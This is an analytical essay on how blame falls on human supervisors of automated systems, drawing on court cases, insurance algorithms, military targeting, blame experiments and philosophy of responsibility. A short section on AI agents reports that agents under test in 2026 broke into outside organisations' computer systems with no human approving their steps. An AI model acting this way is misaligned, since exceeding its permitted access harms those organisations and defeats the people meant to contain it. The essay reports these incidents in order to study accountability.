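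The doctors probably also had effective control. One of them testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. The clinic's own technician had taken the measurements, and the doctors could have had a specialist look at the images. They had also chosen to offer the programme. *Sampson* is therefore weak evidence that doctors take the blame for errors they couldn't have caught, though it is good evidence that a licence can protect a software company from a negligence claim.

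Contracts can also shift liability to developers. Mello and Guha think hospitals have bargaining power because many developers want their business and their data. They recommend contracts that make developers pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals pay for misuse. A hospital can negotiate such terms, but its doctors usually have to use whatever software it buys.

### Nursing-home stays and nH Predict

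In American health insurance, a reviewer's approval may protect the company without anyone blaming the reviewer. The best-documented example is nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares details such as the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with those of six million others. Its owner, NaviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with taxpayer funding. UnitedHealth, the largest of those insurers, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

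In a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the algorithm. They described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and a NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria for coverage. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars.

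The medical director's formal role was to judge whether a patient met Medicare's criteria, but in practice NaviHealth's staff worked under targets. The company first told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, then narrowed this to 1 per cent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' (2024) account of the STAT series. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, STAT describes the 1 per cent figure as an overall target and says employees could lose their jobs for departing from the projections.

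An overall target leaves very little room for exceptions. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients, each with a projected stay of 15 days, or 1,500 days in total. A 3 per cent target allows 45 extra days, and a 1 per cent target allows 15. Under the 1 per cent target, one patient who needs two more weeks would use nearly the whole allowance, unless others left early. The case manager then has a reason to refuse the next patient extra days that is unrelated to that patient's health. Porter and colleagues warn about this kind of conflict between duties. Herman explained in KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024) that some employees spoke of a "moral crisis".

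NaviHealth told STAT that it based its coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. It said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps families and carers to plan. On this account, reviewers decide and the algorithm informs them. That could be literally true even if the reports about targets are accurate, because a reviewer can justify a denial entirely by Medicare's criteria while timing it to take effect on the projected date.

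In November 2023, a lawsuit in Minnesota accused UnitedHealth and NaviHealth of systematically using the algorithm to deny claims. UnitedHealth said the suit had no merit and again denied that the tool determined coverage, Healthcare Dive reported. The complaint alleges that the company disciplines employees who don't follow the predictions and that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. Federal records reviewed by STAT showed that most denials of skilled nursing care were eventually overturned. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so wrong decisions may be less common among unchallenged denials, which make up nearly all denials if the complaint's figure is roughly right.

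The reviewers had limited effective control, but they are not in a moral crumple zone because critics have faulted the insurer and its algorithm instead. Their approval still helps the company, which can answer questions about the algorithm by saying that the algorithm didn't decide. This is agency laundering in reverse, since the company may have used human decisions to avoid explaining a technology. Judges and reporters eventually looked beyond that answer, but Walter had to spend her life savings while she waited.

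### Approving code that AI wrote

Amazon reportedly requires a senior engineer's approval for changes to its software that colleagues have made with AI. This gives the senior engineer formal control over whether the new code is used. Unlike a doctor looking at a prediction, she can read every line and run tests, so the code itself doesn't prevent her from having effective control.

Her main constraint is likely to be time. Suppose she can carefully review 300 lines an hour and has two hours a day for it, which allows her to check 600 lines. If colleagues start using AI and send her 3,000 lines a day, she can read a fifth of them properly or skim them all. She has the authority to reject a change, but rejecting four-fifths of her colleagues' work would soon lead to a dispute with her manager.

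If a change she skimmed causes an outage, the company's records will show that she approved it, but probably not how many other changes were waiting that afternoon. A rule like Amazon's therefore makes it easier to blame her, though its existence doesn't prove that anyone has been blamed unfairly. The rule could also improve safety if the company gives reviewers enough time and accepts slower releases.

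Office workers who pass on an AI system's forecast or ranking are accountable for a result they can only partly explain. They can say why they trusted the system, but often not why it ranked one applicant above another.

### Commanders and operators

Military personnel may have to approve an AI system's output when a mistake would kill civilians. Devitt (2022) argues that armed forces could place conscientious people where they can't exercise their own moral judgement, then leave them to take the blame. She calls these people "cooked apples" to distinguish them from the "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately and the "mad apples" who have broken down under the strain of war.

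A commander has a legal duty to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent violations of the laws of war. Devitt cites an argument that commanders must therefore keep enough control over autonomous weapons to fulfil that duty, which includes understanding a weapon's limits and restricting where and when it operates. The operator can be in a worse position. If an AI system combines infrared images, past movements and other data into a theory about who is meeting in a building, the operator may have little time and no independent way to check it. The operator could kill the wrong people by following the system, or end up choosing a worse option by rejecting it.

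Devitt doesn't think AI should be kept out of targeting. She cites the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and identified ways AI could help. It might warn that civilians had entered an area since the last check, or recognise a protected symbol that soldiers had missed. If such warnings prove reliable, an operator could be blamed for ignoring them as well as for trusting a bad one, a dilemma doctors also face.

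Devitt predicts that society will probably punish the operator. She supports this partly by analogy with the Uber crash in Tempe, but the analogy is limited because Uber's safety driver could see the road for herself. She also draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries blame individuals for disproportionate civilian deaths when the causes often lie in rules of engagement and standard procedures. Crawford's argument gives some reason to expect that armed forces would treat an AI-assisted mistake the same way, but it isn't evidence that they have.

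Operators may also blame themselves. Moral injury is the psychological harm that people suffer when they feel that they have acted against their own ethics or that the institution they serve has betrayed them, and it can occur even if no court or newspaper blames them. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15 per cent of pilots of remotely controlled aircraft had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but stresses that most such pilots have neither PTSD nor moral injury. These pilots were flying drones rather than approving AI recommendations, so the study shows only that distance from the battlefield doesn't protect everyone. AI might also reduce self-blame. Devitt cites research suggesting that people feel less responsible when they work with humanlike machines, and use them as scapegoats when things go badly.

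Keeping records doesn't settle who deserves the blame. Devitt examined the software company Palantir's marketing for a military AI platform. Palantir promises a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do, which could establish who approved a strike. But Devitt found no clear public explanation of how an operator could verify the information on the screen, and investigators would need to know that before judging whether the approval was careless.

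### AI agents with nobody in the driving seat

During tests in 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little or no human direction, broke into outside organisations' computer systems. No doctor, engineer or driver had approved the individual steps. Responsibility fell instead on organisations, namely laboratories and an evaluation contractor, which either accepted it or were assigned it by others.

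This suggests that a moral crumple zone is less likely to form when no individual is close enough to the failure to look like its cause. People then have more reason to ask who built the system, who set up the test and who was supposed to contain it. But these were only a few incidents, and a laboratory testing its own agents is often both developer and operator, so it has fewer people to pass the blame to than a company whose employee uses an agent bought from someone else. A contractor could also take the blame in a laboratory's place, although a contracting company with lawyers and a say in how the test is run is better protected than a safety driver on an hourly wage.

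Porter and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't take the blame for what it does, because it can't choose to act differently. A business that wants someone to answer for its agents may therefore appoint an employee to approve their actions. If the agents request 960 approvals in an eight-hour shift, the employee has 30 seconds for each and, as the nearest operator, could be blamed for actions they had little time to check.

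## Do people blame the human more than the machine?

Elish's few cases don't show whether people usually blame the operator for a failure that the operator and the machine shared. Psychologists have tested this with vignettes, short invented stories in which they change one detail, such as whether the backup driver is a person or a computer. Whom people blame depends heavily on who makes a mistake in the story.

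### One mistake or two

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) reports the best-known experiments. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup who monitors the main driver and should correct any error. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine driver with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot.

In most of the studies, a pedestrian died in one of two ways:

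- **Only the backup errs.** The main driver is on a safe course, and the backup swerves into the pedestrian.
- **Both err.** The main driver heads towards the pedestrian, and the backup does nothing.

Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The scores for the two drivers didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both heavily.

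The first study had 786 American participants, recruited online. When only the backup erred, it made almost no difference what the backup was. A machine scored 84 and a human 87, while the driver who had done nothing wrong scored below 20. When both erred, the human came off worse. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give these averages:

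| Main driver | Backup | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed a human backup about equally whether the driver was a machine (73) or another human (74). But they blamed a machine driver less when its backup was a human (57) than when it was another machine (68). The machine driver behaved identically in both stories, so the difference came from the human's presence. This is stronger evidence for Elish's claim that the operator shields the technology than for her claim that blame concentrates on the operator.

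Participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't explain why they blamed it less. Awad and Levine don't settle on a reason. People may be unsure what it means to blame a machine.

The human got more blame in all five studies when both drivers erred, but the size of the gap varied a great deal:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Story | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
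|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Made to look like a news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Made to look like a news article | 2.6 |

The last result is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and it shows only a small gap. People gave the human about 69 points and the machine about 67. The gap probably fell from 10.7 to 2.6 because the participants were different. Those in the first three studies had a median age in the early thirties, compared with 49 in the national sample. The more realistic presentation can't explain the drop, because both of those studies used it. Still, 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more.

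### Studies that find more blame for the machine

Liu and Du reported the opposite result in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2021. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver when a partly automated car crashed. Other experiments described the same accident with either an autonomous car or an ordinary driver, and in several of them people blamed the autonomous car more.

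The studies may disagree partly because different things go wrong in their stories. When only the automation makes a mistake, Awad and Levine's participants also blame it far more, giving 84 points to a machine that swerved into a pedestrian and 19 to the human who had been driving safely. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in three studies that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. It also found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. A news story that opens with the driver's phone may therefore reduce blame on the manufacturer, even if nothing in the story defends the company.

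Comparing a driverless car with a human driver also differs from asking people to divide blame between a car and its driver in one crash. People might hold a driverless car to a higher standard and still excuse a partly automated one when its driver could have intervened. Awad and Levine found only the second effect. In their second study, a fully automated car and a lone human driver both scored 76 when they failed to swerve.

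Answers also depend on whether the questionnaire mentions the maker. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm caused by autonomous vehicles and robots. As the humans became less involved, participants blamed them less and blamed manufacturers and technology executives more. A participant who can choose only between "the driver" and "the car" cannot directly blame the maker. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about the company, then pooled the answers. In their third study, they also asked about the car's programmer. They included those answers in the 2018 version and found no reliable difference between human and machine when both erred, but left them out of the published version and found the gap of 3.6 points.

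When both drivers erred, people blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was driving or acting as backup. In the second study, the backup got about 7 points less blame than the main driver, and in the national sample the role made no reliable difference. If this holds outside the laboratory, a supervisor isn't blamed mainly for being the last person who could have prevented the accident.

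Severity is another possible explanation, since people generally assign more blame when injuries are worse. Awad and Levine can't test this because someone died in every story. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, varied severity in a setting without cars. They described a bank employee who processed loans with a partner, either an AI or another human, and left it unclear who had caused a mistake. In one study, the 602 participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI. This difference varied only slightly with severity, from 11 points out of 100 for a filing error to 14 for a serious mistake.

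Working with an AI raised the bank employee's own score but not the human backup's score in the car study. The results probably differed because the car stories specified what each driver had done wrong. When the facts are unclear, people seem to assume that the human was in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues' data support this, since participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and this perception statistically accounted for the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, so the results need independent replication.

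### Which choice makes a doctor look worse?

Mock-juror studies usually ask about a doctor who has received advice from an AI system. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient.

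Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
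|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| High dose | Accepts | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | High | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Doctors are most exposed when they reject advice to give standard care. In 2020 the gap between accepting and rejecting that advice was 1.9 points. This is a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 1.14), meaning the averages differed by more than one standard deviation.

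But the doctor who rejected standard advice also gave an unusually high dose on her own initiative. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's support from the effect of the dose. For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in the 2020 study and by 0.42 points, about a third as much, in the 2023 study. American jurors may therefore give a doctor some protection for following an AI system, even one whose advice turned out badly.

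Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. Both groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but when the AI recommended the high dose, they judged accepting and rejecting that advice about equally reasonable.

A 2025 experiment in radiology tested what happens when a doctor overlooks something that AI has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain:

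- When the story didn't mention AI, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50 per cent did.
- When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75 per cent did.

The radiologist made the same error each time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI system. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people may expect AI to be nearly perfect. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's "all clear" was wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

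*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors again considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Those told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once were almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient than those told that the radiologist had looked twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The jurors apparently gave credit for the visible effort of a second look, though one could argue that missing the bleed twice is worse.

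*Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a clinician may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Mock jurors' judgments suggest that agreeing with the AI is usually legally safer, which gives doctors a selfish reason to defer to it even when they have doubts. But Tobia and colleagues point out that liability also depends on whether the patient is harmed, so a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous may reduce her overall risk of liability by rejecting it.

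These participants judged only the doctor and had no option to blame the software company. The experiments can therefore show what makes a doctor look careless, but not whether doctors become liability sinks.

### Whether supervisors feel responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) measured only how responsible people felt, which can differ from how much others blame them. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen showed six actions, and depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Every action in the final flight led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one.

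Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the other groups. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. The effect was large. By a standard conversion of the test result, the number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers. But people with two options felt as responsible as people with six.

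The participants with one option did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. They could reject the one action offered, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a "pseudo-choice" because rejecting the action could not save the drone. The same participants made the best decisions in the first nine flights, when the AI always left the correct action available. A company could therefore restrict its supervisors' choices for a good safety reason and end up with supervisors who don't feel responsible for what they approve.

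Nobody asked outsiders to judge these drone operators, so it's unclear whether they would excuse an operator who had a single button to press or blame her for pressing it.

Nyilasy and colleagues did collect both kinds of judgement, though their participants only imagined the situation. In a study with 601 people, some imagined being the bank employee and others judged the employee from outside:

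| Who judges the employee | Responsibility with a human partner | Responsibility with an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee (imagined) | 45 | 56 | 10 points (*d* = 0.46) |
| An outsider | 55 | 64 | 9 points (*d* = 0.40) |

An AI partner raised both ratings by a similar amount. But outsiders assigned the employee roughly 8 to 10 points more than people assigned to themselves, regardless of the partner. Two other studies in which people imagined being the employee found the same effect of an AI partner, with *d* values of 0.24 and 0.52.

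These results seem to contradict the research Devitt cites, in which people felt less responsible when they worked with humanlike machines, and they also seem to differ from the drone results. People may feel responsible when they think they had room to decide, which would explain both the bank and the drone results. The imaginary bank employee had a partner and no stated limits, while a drone operator with one option had almost no room to decide. It is also easier to accept responsibility for an imaginary loan than for a real one that could get you fired.

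Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their human users, although they strongly regarded the assistants as tools. They also gave active assistants more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones.

### From vignettes to verdicts and headlines

Vignettes are good at isolating causes. If two groups read stories that differ only in the word "machine", that word explains the difference in their ratings. Vignettes are much worse at predicting how a particular case will end. Awad and Levine argue that judgements about other people's conduct may carry over to real life better than predictions of one's own behaviour, but they acknowledge that people judging a real accident also encounter emotional details and other people's opinions.

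Unlike survey participants, jurors hear opposing experts, have to agree on a verdict, and may spend days learning how a system was designed. Awad and Levine predicted that juries would go too easy on carmakers when both driver and car had erred. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, but it also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla. Researchers could not have predicted that award from blame ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

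These experiments are even weaker evidence about prosecutors, since none of them sampled any. Prosecutors have to decide what they can prove against a particular defendant, and they can't charge a car. In Gardena it was easier to prove that a driver had run a red light than that a company had designed its software recklessly. So a prosecutor with no bias in favour of machines might still charge only the human.

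News coverage raises a different problem because reporters choose which mistakes readers hear about. The imitation news articles in Awad and Levine's last two studies described both errors, while a real article might mention only one. They cite the Uber crash in Tempe and the first fatal Autopilot crash, in May 2016, as evidence that their results match real coverage. After the Autopilot crash, reports spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence of this. Both examples fit, but two famous crashes are the same kind of evidence Elish already had.

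No systematic study seems to have measured how news stories or court decisions divide blame between supervisors and automated systems. Mello and Guha's review of court cases comes closest, but it does not compare the blame assigned to humans and machines. Court records would also give an incomplete picture because most successful malpractice claims are settled. A better study would start with a full list of accidents, such as the crash reports that carmakers must send to NHTSA, and compare what investigators found with whom reporters, prosecutors and courts blamed. It would also need to include accidents that never made the news, where a driver may have accepted blame without anyone examining the car.

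## When is it fair to hold a supervisor responsible?

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whom they ought to blame. When Elish says that operators receive responsibility that belongs elsewhere, she relies on a moral argument that she never sets out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over the outcome and knew what they were doing.
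2. Some supervisors lack control, knowledge or both.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame those supervisors.

Philosophers call the two requirements for responsibility the control condition and the knowledge condition. According to Porter and colleagues, a person meets the control condition if they could in practice have chosen not to cause the harm. Someone acting under duress does not meet it. A person meets the knowledge condition if they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Devitt adds that ignorance doesn't excuse people who kept themselves uninformed, so a supervisor can't escape blame by skipping the safety briefing.

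The claim that some supervisors lack control is factual, and it is clearly true of a driver who needs five seconds to respond and gets three. It is harder to say whether blame requires control over the outcome and, if it does, when the supervisor must have had it.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People often reach the wrong answer because they slide from one meaning of "responsible" to another. Porter and colleagues separate four, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. All four apply to Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe:

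- **Causal responsibility.** Her failure to brake helped to cause the death. A cause only has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result, so the software's failure to track the pedestrian was a cause too.
- **Role responsibility.** Uber had given her the task of watching the road.
- **Legal liability.** She pleaded guilty to endangerment.
- **Moral responsibility.** It is reasonable to ask for her reasons if she met the control and knowledge conditions. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

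A person must have caused a harm to deserve blame for it, but neither causing it nor having had the job of preventing it is sufficient. A moral crumple zone can form when people overlook this and reason that because the driver was there to stop the crash, the crash was the driver's fault.

NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think it is enough to remember that cause and blame are different, since investigators who avoid discussing causes may learn less from an accident.

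### Luck

Suppose two safety drivers each look at their phones for five seconds on the same road, on different nights. The first driver meets no one, but a pedestrian steps out in front of the second driver's car and is killed. Neither driver controlled whether anyone would be crossing, yet prosecutors would charge only the second with causing a death. Philosophers call this the problem of *moral luck*, because people seem to deserve different treatment for something they didn't control.

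Both drivers seem to deserve the same blame for looking away, while the death affects other things, such as who must pay compensation and who owes the family an explanation. One could instead conclude that the driver who killed someone deserves more blame, and that blame doesn't require control over the outcome, but this seems less fair. If the drivers are equally to blame, the argument about supervisors should be revised slightly to say that blame requires control over one's own conduct and the risk it creates, but not over everything that decides whether the risk turns into a death.

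Under the repaired argument, a driver who had no time to respond is still excused, but one who was looking at a phone is not. The Tempe case was also unfair in a way that doesn't depend on Vasquez being innocent, because other Uber safety drivers had broken the phone rule too. If people judge only the lapse that leads to a death, they blame one person's character for a failing that was common in a badly designed job.

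### Choices made earlier

A supervisor may lack control at the moment of an accident because of something they freely did beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drunk driver. By the time of the crash the driver is too drunk to control the car, but they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers trace responsibility for the crash back to that choice, and call this *tracing*. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

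It is reasonable to trace a driver's responsibility for a crash back to the free choice to pick up a phone, even if nobody could have braked in the second that remained. But a company might trace a supervisor's responsibility much further back, to the day they accepted the job, which would make anyone paid to prevent crashes responsible for every crash they fail to prevent.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who is normally supposed to defer to the aircraft's collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Before flying, the pilot has a duty to check, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips a check he could have made and later can't avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to him. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they let him down through no fault of his own, responsibility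 may trace back to them. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unreasonably difficult.

Accepting a supervisory job can be a choice of this kind only if the person could find out what the machine does badly and what the job would demand, the job is possible to do, and the person had some real freedom to refuse it or stop. A driver who needs the wages and learns about the software's weaknesses only after a crash has hardly made such a choice.

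### One safety driver, four versions

Imagine a company is testing a self-driving delivery van with a safety driver behind the wheel. A man is kneeling in the road to fix his bicycle chain. The van doesn't recognise him as a person and hits him at 50 km/h. He had been in plain view for eight seconds, and an average driver would need about three seconds to react and two more to stop. Whether the safety driver deserves blame depends on facts that a short news report might leave out.

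| Version | Her position when the man came into view | Earlier choice that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and rested | She knew the van could miss people near the ground, and the brake worked | She picked up her phone |
| Untrained | The brake worked, but she believed the van would stop | The company sent her out without training |
| Forbidden to stop the van | She saw the danger, but the company disciplines drivers who brake | The company made the rule |
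| Asleep | She could do nothing | It depends on why she was asleep |

The trained and rested driver deserves blame because she had the knowledge, means and time to act but gave up the chance.

The untrained driver was watching and saw the man, but she expected the van to slow down, as it had for every other pedestrian that week. By the time she doubted that it would, it was too late to intervene. Taking the job doesn't make her responsible, because she couldn't have known to ask about people who kneel. If the company had offered a briefing and she had skipped it, blaming her would be much fairer.

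If the company had disconnected the brake pedal, the driver who was forbidden to stop would have had no control and would deserve no blame. If the pedal worked and she risked only a reprimand, she should have pressed it, because a man's life matters more than her disciplinary record. But if her manager had punished her the previous week for stopping for a plastic bag, and she now hesitated for four seconds, she would share responsibility for the delay with her manager.

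Similarly, in a well-known thought experiment, a captain sets the terms of another man's choice. He tells the man, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm attributes responsibility to the captain, who created the threat, rather than to Jim. The safety driver has a better option than Jim, so she can't pass all the responsibility to her employer.

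The sleeping driver is like the drunk driver if she stayed up all night playing games. If she told her manager that she couldn't stay awake for a third night shift and he sent her out anyway, he is mainly responsible. She may also have dozed off because nothing had happened for hours. Drivers don't choose to fall asleep this way, but one who notices that she is getting drowsy can pull over if the company lets her.

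It is hard to believe that all four drivers deserve the same blame, as they would if accepting the job were all that mattered. Tracing also supports blaming the company that uses it to blame the driver. The company's managers chose the software, the shifts and the training, and they had far more time and information than the driver had on the road.

### When nobody seems responsible

In each of these versions, we can find someone who made a bad choice. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines we may not be able to. People normally hold a machine's designers, owners or controllers responsible for its errors, because they set the limits on what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can act in ways that none of them programmed or could foresee. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Matthias presented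 this as a dilemma in which society must either use such machines and accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do, or give up their benefits. Robert Sparrow raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons in 2007. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

A responsibility gap, where there seems to be nobody to blame, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where people blame the wrong person or blame one person too much. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes a clash between the human desire for retribution and the lack of anyone suitable to punish. After a death, the supervisor is an obvious candidate because she was present and her job description gave her nominal control. If people mistake that for effective control, she appears to meet the conditions for blame, and they stop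 looking for anyone else to hold responsible, even though nobody has shown that she could have prevented the death.

This would also explain why participants in the bank-loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI.

#### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argue that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his view as being that there is no gap once we are clear about what responsibility means. Others rely on a form of tracing, in which people who choose to deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for what it does because they made that choice.

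The deployment argument is convincing when a company releases a product knowing it can't predict how the product will behave. It gives much less reason to blame a supervisor, who usually didn't decide to deploy the system. It also leaves open how much blame a company deserves if it tested the system carefully and something very unlikely still happened.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome when we face tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and every option has a serious moral cost. An example is a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. People can accept the burden of such a decision themselves, which Danaher calls *responsibilisation*, but he thinks one advantage of autonomous machines is that we can leave the decision to them and accept a gap instead. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* favours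 responsibilisation and extends it to cases such as a radiologist who defers to an AI system without being able to know whether it is right.

Even if Danaher is correct about tragic choices, most accidents involving supervisors are not tragic in his sense. There was no moral reason for Uber's car to hit a pedestrian. If a hospital let a machine allocate the ventilator to spare its doctors the burden of choosing, then made one of them approve the result, that doctor would bear the burden again with little of the control. The radiologist's case is different if she takes on the responsibility willingly, but an employer who assigns it to her can't claim that she volunteered.

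#### Four gaps

The word "gap" also covers several problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four in 2021, and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews their distinction. Applied to a supervised system, the four gaps look like this:

- **Culpability.** Nobody can fairly receive the blame or the legal penalty for a harm.
- **Moral accountability.** The people involved can't understand or explain what happened well enough to account for it to others.
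- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an adequate account of a decision from a public body that used the system.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who should prevent harm don't know that this is their duty, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Blaming a supervisor appears to deal with culpability, but it does nothing about the other three. The public still doesn't know why the van failed to recognise a kneeling man, and the next driver still has no training.

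### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent these gaps by specifying what kind of control people need to keep. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where some militaries thought it was enough to have an operator somewhere in the process. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose, because an operator may have little time, incomplete knowledge, and a screen that presents information misleadingly.

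Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work well, but it was detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

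The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. This is stricter than finding someone to blame afterwards, because the responsible person must be in a position to prevent harm.

The untrained driver shows how both conditions can fail. A person in the road gave her and the van's designers the same moral reason to stop. The van responded to something narrower, perhaps an upright human shape, so it didn't track that reason. The driver knew people would hold her responsible for a crash, but she didn't understand the van's limits. The engineers understood its limits but assumed the driver would make up for them. So nobody had both kinds of understanding, even though a human sat behind the wheel with a working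 brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation in the military, where programmers leave the responsibility to commanders who overestimate the weapon.

A trained and rested driver could meet the tracing condition, but the van would still fail to track the reason to stop. Someone other than the supervisor could also meet the tracing condition, such as an engineer or a manager with authority over the tests.

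These conditions don't settle every case, because people still have to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral question rather than a technical one. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make a system good. A commander could keep meaningful control of a weapon while knowingly using it for an unlawful attack.

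### Owing an answer without deserving blame

The argument about control and knowledge concerns only blame. A supervisor who deserves none may still owe something to the people harmed. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends this view with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to say that the accident has nothing to do with him and drive on. The child's family can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

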